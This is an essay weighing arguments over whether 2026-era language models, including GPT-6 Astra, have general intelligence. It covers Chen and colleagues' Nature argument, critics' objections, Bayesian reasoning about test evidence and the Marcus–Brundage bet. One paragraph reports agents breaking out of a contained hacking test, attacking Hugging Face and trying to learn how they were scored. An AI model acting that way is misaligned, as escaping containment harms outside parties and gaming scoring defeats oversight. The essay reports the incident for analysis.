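Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the best-known AI textbook, made an early version of this case in the 2023 Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slower, less reliable and harder to use than later computers, but it could follow loops and conditional instructions, which made it a general-purpose machine, unlike earlier calculating devices. They think the language models of 2023 were likewise already general, however much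 later models improve on them.

The comparison with computers rightly separates generality from capability, but it is less helpful as evidence that current models are general. A mathematician can work out from a computer's instructions which calculations it could do with enough time and memory, but evaluators have to test a language model to find out which tasks it will do, because nobody can work that out from its design.

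### The argument in four steps

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, published a fuller version in *Nature* in February 2026, under the title *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
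2. We should judge whether a machine has it by the kinds of evidence we accept for people.
3. Current large language models supply that evidence.
4. Current large language models therefore have general intelligence.

A passage quoted in Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) defines breadth as abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance in them. Clear cases determine what counts as "sufficient". For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

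Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is irrelevant because hardly any human reaches it.

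The conclusion follows if the premises are true. However, language models fall somewhere between a calculator, which is clearly not general, and a person, who clearly is. Two people can agree about both cases and still disagree about whether a chatbot's abilities are enough to make it general.

### Whether the argument changes the meaning of AGI

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including the ability to transfer knowledge to new situations. In their view, recent definitions weaken this to good performance on benchmarks or replace it with economic output.

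The history of the word is a weak basis for this objection. AGI has had several meanings, and the physicist who invented the term has said that AGI is already here, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that formula gives every agent a score and sets no level at which an agent becomes an AGI, so it can't show that a model has fallen short.

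The objection is stronger without the history. A system could show breadth and depth on tasks its training covered and still do badly on unfamiliar ones, as the sceptical hypothesis about training coverage predicts. Olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions are poor tests of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, because developers can prepare models for them. Chen and colleagues discuss the charge that models merely recombine patterns from their training data, so they seem to agree that success on new problems matters. The definition would be clearer if it included success on new problems.

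The definition of AGI also seems to shift within the article. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues start from a common description of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later they dismiss the idea that AGI needs a body as a bias towards humans, although their own starting point refers to humans. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but remembering clearly is, and the shift matters there too. A model without lasting memory might have "sufficient" breadth but could hardly do "almost all" the cognitive tasks people can do.

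Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on physical ability. Will Conner replies, also on Daily Nous, that people who think a body is necessary usually mean that an intelligent system must get feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Hawking did this all his life. Newer evidence helps Chen and colleagues, because a model in a harness also gets feedback, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC games. But that feedback comes from software, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could learn to work in a kitchen.

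Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that view. Someone who denies that humans, the clearest example, have general intelligence will also reject the argument, whatever language models can do.

### Whether a test for people also works for machines

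Chen and colleagues write that we infer other people's intelligence from accumulated evidence of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They want us to judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that we know not only how other people behave but also that they have brains like ours and grew up and went to school as we did. He says a glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that skilled people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he thinks it is reasonable, and not a bias, to want stronger evidence from a computer than from a person who gives the same answers.

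Exams show how this works. Suppose we want to know whether a candidate has wide legal ability, and before the exam we think it equally likely that they do or don't. By Bayes' rule,

odds of wide ability after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with wide ability / chance of passing without it)

The figures below are invented:

| Candidate and test | Chance of passing with wide ability | Chance of passing without it | Probability of wide ability after a pass |
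|---|---|---|---|
| Person, standard exam | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Model trained on many similar questions, same exam | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Same model, task unlike any in its training | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Passing the exam is good evidence that a person has wide ability, because people rarely pass without it. It is almost no evidence about the model, which would probably have passed with or without wide ability. Passing even ten such exams, if the results were independent, would raise the odds that the model has wide ability only to about 3.2 to 1, while passing one unfamiliar task would raise them to 9 to 1. Evidence therefore accumulates slowly when it all comes from subjects the model trained on. Judging people and machines fairly means requiring the same ability of both, which may take different tests.

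Quattrociocchi and colleagues give examples of misleading results. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting the judges' gullibility. On medical benchmarks, some models stayed accurate even when the researchers withheld key information, so the questions can't have measured what their designers intended. In another study, models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers.

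Salvaggio objects that engineers build language models to produce text that looks intelligent, so treating such text as proof of intelligence is circular. He attributes the mistake to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

That description fits behaviourism better. Functionalists define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, interacts with other mental states and leads to behaviour, regardless of what the system is made of. A functionalist can therefore deny that Block's table of stored replies is intelligent, because nothing inside it plays those roles. Maudlin uses a similar table to show that the right outputs don't prove intelligence. He is right that they don't guarantee it by definition, but nobody could build such a table, so in practice good answers on a wide range of subjects must come from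 something else. He adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

A functionalist can also answer the charge of circularity. Designing for a test is a problem only when the test is a sign of some further ability, as a bar exam is of the ability to practise law. Engineers can design aeroplanes to fly and then test them by flying them, because the test is the ability itself. Salvaggio accepts something like this for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can. If a model handled unfamiliar legal cases as well as a good lawyer for years, a functionalist would see no reason to deny that it knows the law. Salvaggio would probably still object, because he thinks intelligence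 involves an inner state that makes discernment possible.

### Unreliability, lasting learning and autonomy

Other critics accept the tests but deny that language models do well enough on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, react to small changes in wording, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. They wrote before Astra's release, and evidence from 2026 has weakened some objections more than others.

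Chen and colleagues answer the charge of unreliability by arguing that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that people also confidently assert false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous responds that a human professor can usually tell where her knowledge runs out, so her listeners know when to check, while a model's errors are unpredictable. The comparison with humans addresses complaints about how often models make mistakes, but not the objection that those mistakes are unpredictable. Models made fewer mistakes on long tasks in 2026, but METR's time horizons and the reworded olympiad problems suggest that their errors were still hard to predict.

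Critics also point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but it leaves out learning efficiency, which Chollet treats as the measure of intelligence. Astra's efficiency in the ARC games, with OpenAI's memory software, is a better answer, although it came after an enormous amount of training.

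There is less evidence of lasting learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says he cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considers it a mere detail whether the model stores what it learns in its weights or in a scratchpad. He is surprised by how much models have achieved with notes, because two years earlier OpenAI would have expected them to need very long inputs instead. Judging memory by its results is reasonable, but those results still need to be measured. A suitable test would give a model several months in a job and check whether it improved as much as a new employee would, and neither the ARC games nor the tests of paid work do this.

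Brockman also says that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions that showed its models how the company does things. They found that some of these instructions now made Astra's work worse, because it had better methods of its own. This weakens the claim that models depend on people to structure their work, though the evidence is a company president's account of his own product.

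Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that this lack of autonomy matters. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, if it had answered every question correctly, would have been intelligent without ever starting a conversation. Conner finds this argument inadequate. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly, and the oracle example doesn't address that idea.

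In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked the website Hugging Face. METR's report in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. The agents therefore pursued aims over many steps that nobody had given them. This is good evidence that models can form intermediate goals, but it is weak evidence that they have lasting goals of their own, because those aims still served the task that people had set.

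The evidence has changed most in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the models' solutions to some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because such problems may have gone unsolved through obscurity rather than difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. If the proof is correct, obscurity can't explain the success. The model might still have only searched and recombined known techniques, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say of the Erdős solutions, but much human mathematics also fits that description.

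### The announcements after GPT-6 Astra

R&D World reports that in the spring of 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and said it would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In September he told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now". He didn't tie this to one model, and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

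Astra doesn't clearly meet the standard Brockman described in the spring. He calls computer use its main improvement, but OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those tasks may be harder than most people's everyday computer work, but a system that fails so many of them hasn't shown that it can do almost everything.

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) states that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But it gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while the Charter refers to autonomy and economically valuable work. The AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or test.

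Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible, but added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this definition, which leaves out most human cognitive skills. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

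On 6 September Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model released in September, so he must have been using a different definition, but he didn't give one. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train the model. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, so his claim needs support from someone else, though The Next Web observes that this interest doesn't make it false. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also thought the evidence was still lacking.

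In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is more positive about the model itself. He calls it impressive and welcomes the symbolic models it builds of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world work, and the best results where a computer can check the answer.

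### How Astra compares with proposed tests of AGI

A week after the launch, AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with proposed tests of general intelligence. Astra did best in mathematics and unfamiliar games, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very advanced problems, and almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two harnesses. Other scores were much lower, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, with tools allowed. These percentages measure different things and have no common pass mark, so they can't be combined into a verdict on whether Astra is general.

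Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Another proposal, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a model without a body can't take it.

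New models sometimes do worse than their predecessors, as Astra did on GDPval-AA, so Astra wouldn't necessarily pass every test an earlier model had passed. The society warns more generally that abilities shown by several systems aren't necessarily abilities of one. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show whether Astra can make such discoveries.

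The same warning applies to Chen and colleagues, who draw their evidence from language models as a group. The Turing-test result came from GPT-4.5 and the olympiad medals from other models. A person with general intelligence has all these abilities at once, so Chen and colleagues need to show that a single system does too. That system could combine several models behind one interface, but evaluators would then have to test the combination that people can use.

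### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

One of the proposals in the society's comparison has a pass mark. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe four of the tasks as typical of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do, apparently in the order of their list:

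| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel equally well; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably produce bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert |
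| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, so he was evidently very confident. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

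Ten completely separate systems can't win the bet for Brundage, but developers may adapt a system to each task. The suggested limit per task is about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work, so adapting a system to eight tasks could take 80 person-weeks. If generality means being able to learn unfamiliar tasks, that much help would count against the system. The terms allow the judges to assess how general a successful system is, so they may take this help into account.

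The bet is still open. Astra has come closest on video games, but "almost any new video game" covers far more than ARC-AGI-3's simple grids. It has also helped to formalise one important proof, but a later clarification requires a system to formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. On long programs, even the specially trained Kimi model failed most of SWE-Marathon's projects. None of the benchmark scores that the AGI Society quotes for Astra measures understanding of films or novels, or the quality of obituaries, legal briefs or screenplays. An unsigned online digest, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. This seems plausible but is second-hand.

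Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The pass mark of eight supports this, because a system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have only six and would need at least two from the hardest group. Almost no human could pass. This is no problem if, as the terms of the bet suggest, success is strong evidence of generality but failure doesn't show a lack of it, in a system or a person.

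### Disagreements about facts and about the word

If both sides could see how Astra performed on every possible task, including months of work in an unfamiliar job, they would settle their disagreements about facts but would still disagree about what to call "general intelligence".

| Disagreement | Would complete results settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether models can learn unfamiliar tasks outside simple games | Yes |
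| Whether notes can replace lasting memory in a real job | Yes |
| Whether users can predict a model's errors | Yes |
| Whether a system without its own goals can be generally intelligent | No |
| Whether humans are general | No |
| How much breadth and depth is "sufficient" | No |

Marcus's question about robustness is one of the factual disagreements. If Astra handled open-ended work as well as it handles the ARC games, he would lose his main objection to its abilities. Conner's question about goals is only partly factual, because more evidence could show which goals a model forms but not whether an oracle that formed none should be called generally intelligent.

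Maudlin's objection is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of "intelligence". Researchers could discover how a model produces its answers and how closely that process resembles human thought. If the process were very different but worked equally well on every new task, Chen and colleagues would call the model generally intelligent, since they don't require a human-like mind. Maudlin wouldn't call it intelligent based on its outputs alone, because he uses the word for what people do when they think, or for something sufficiently similar.
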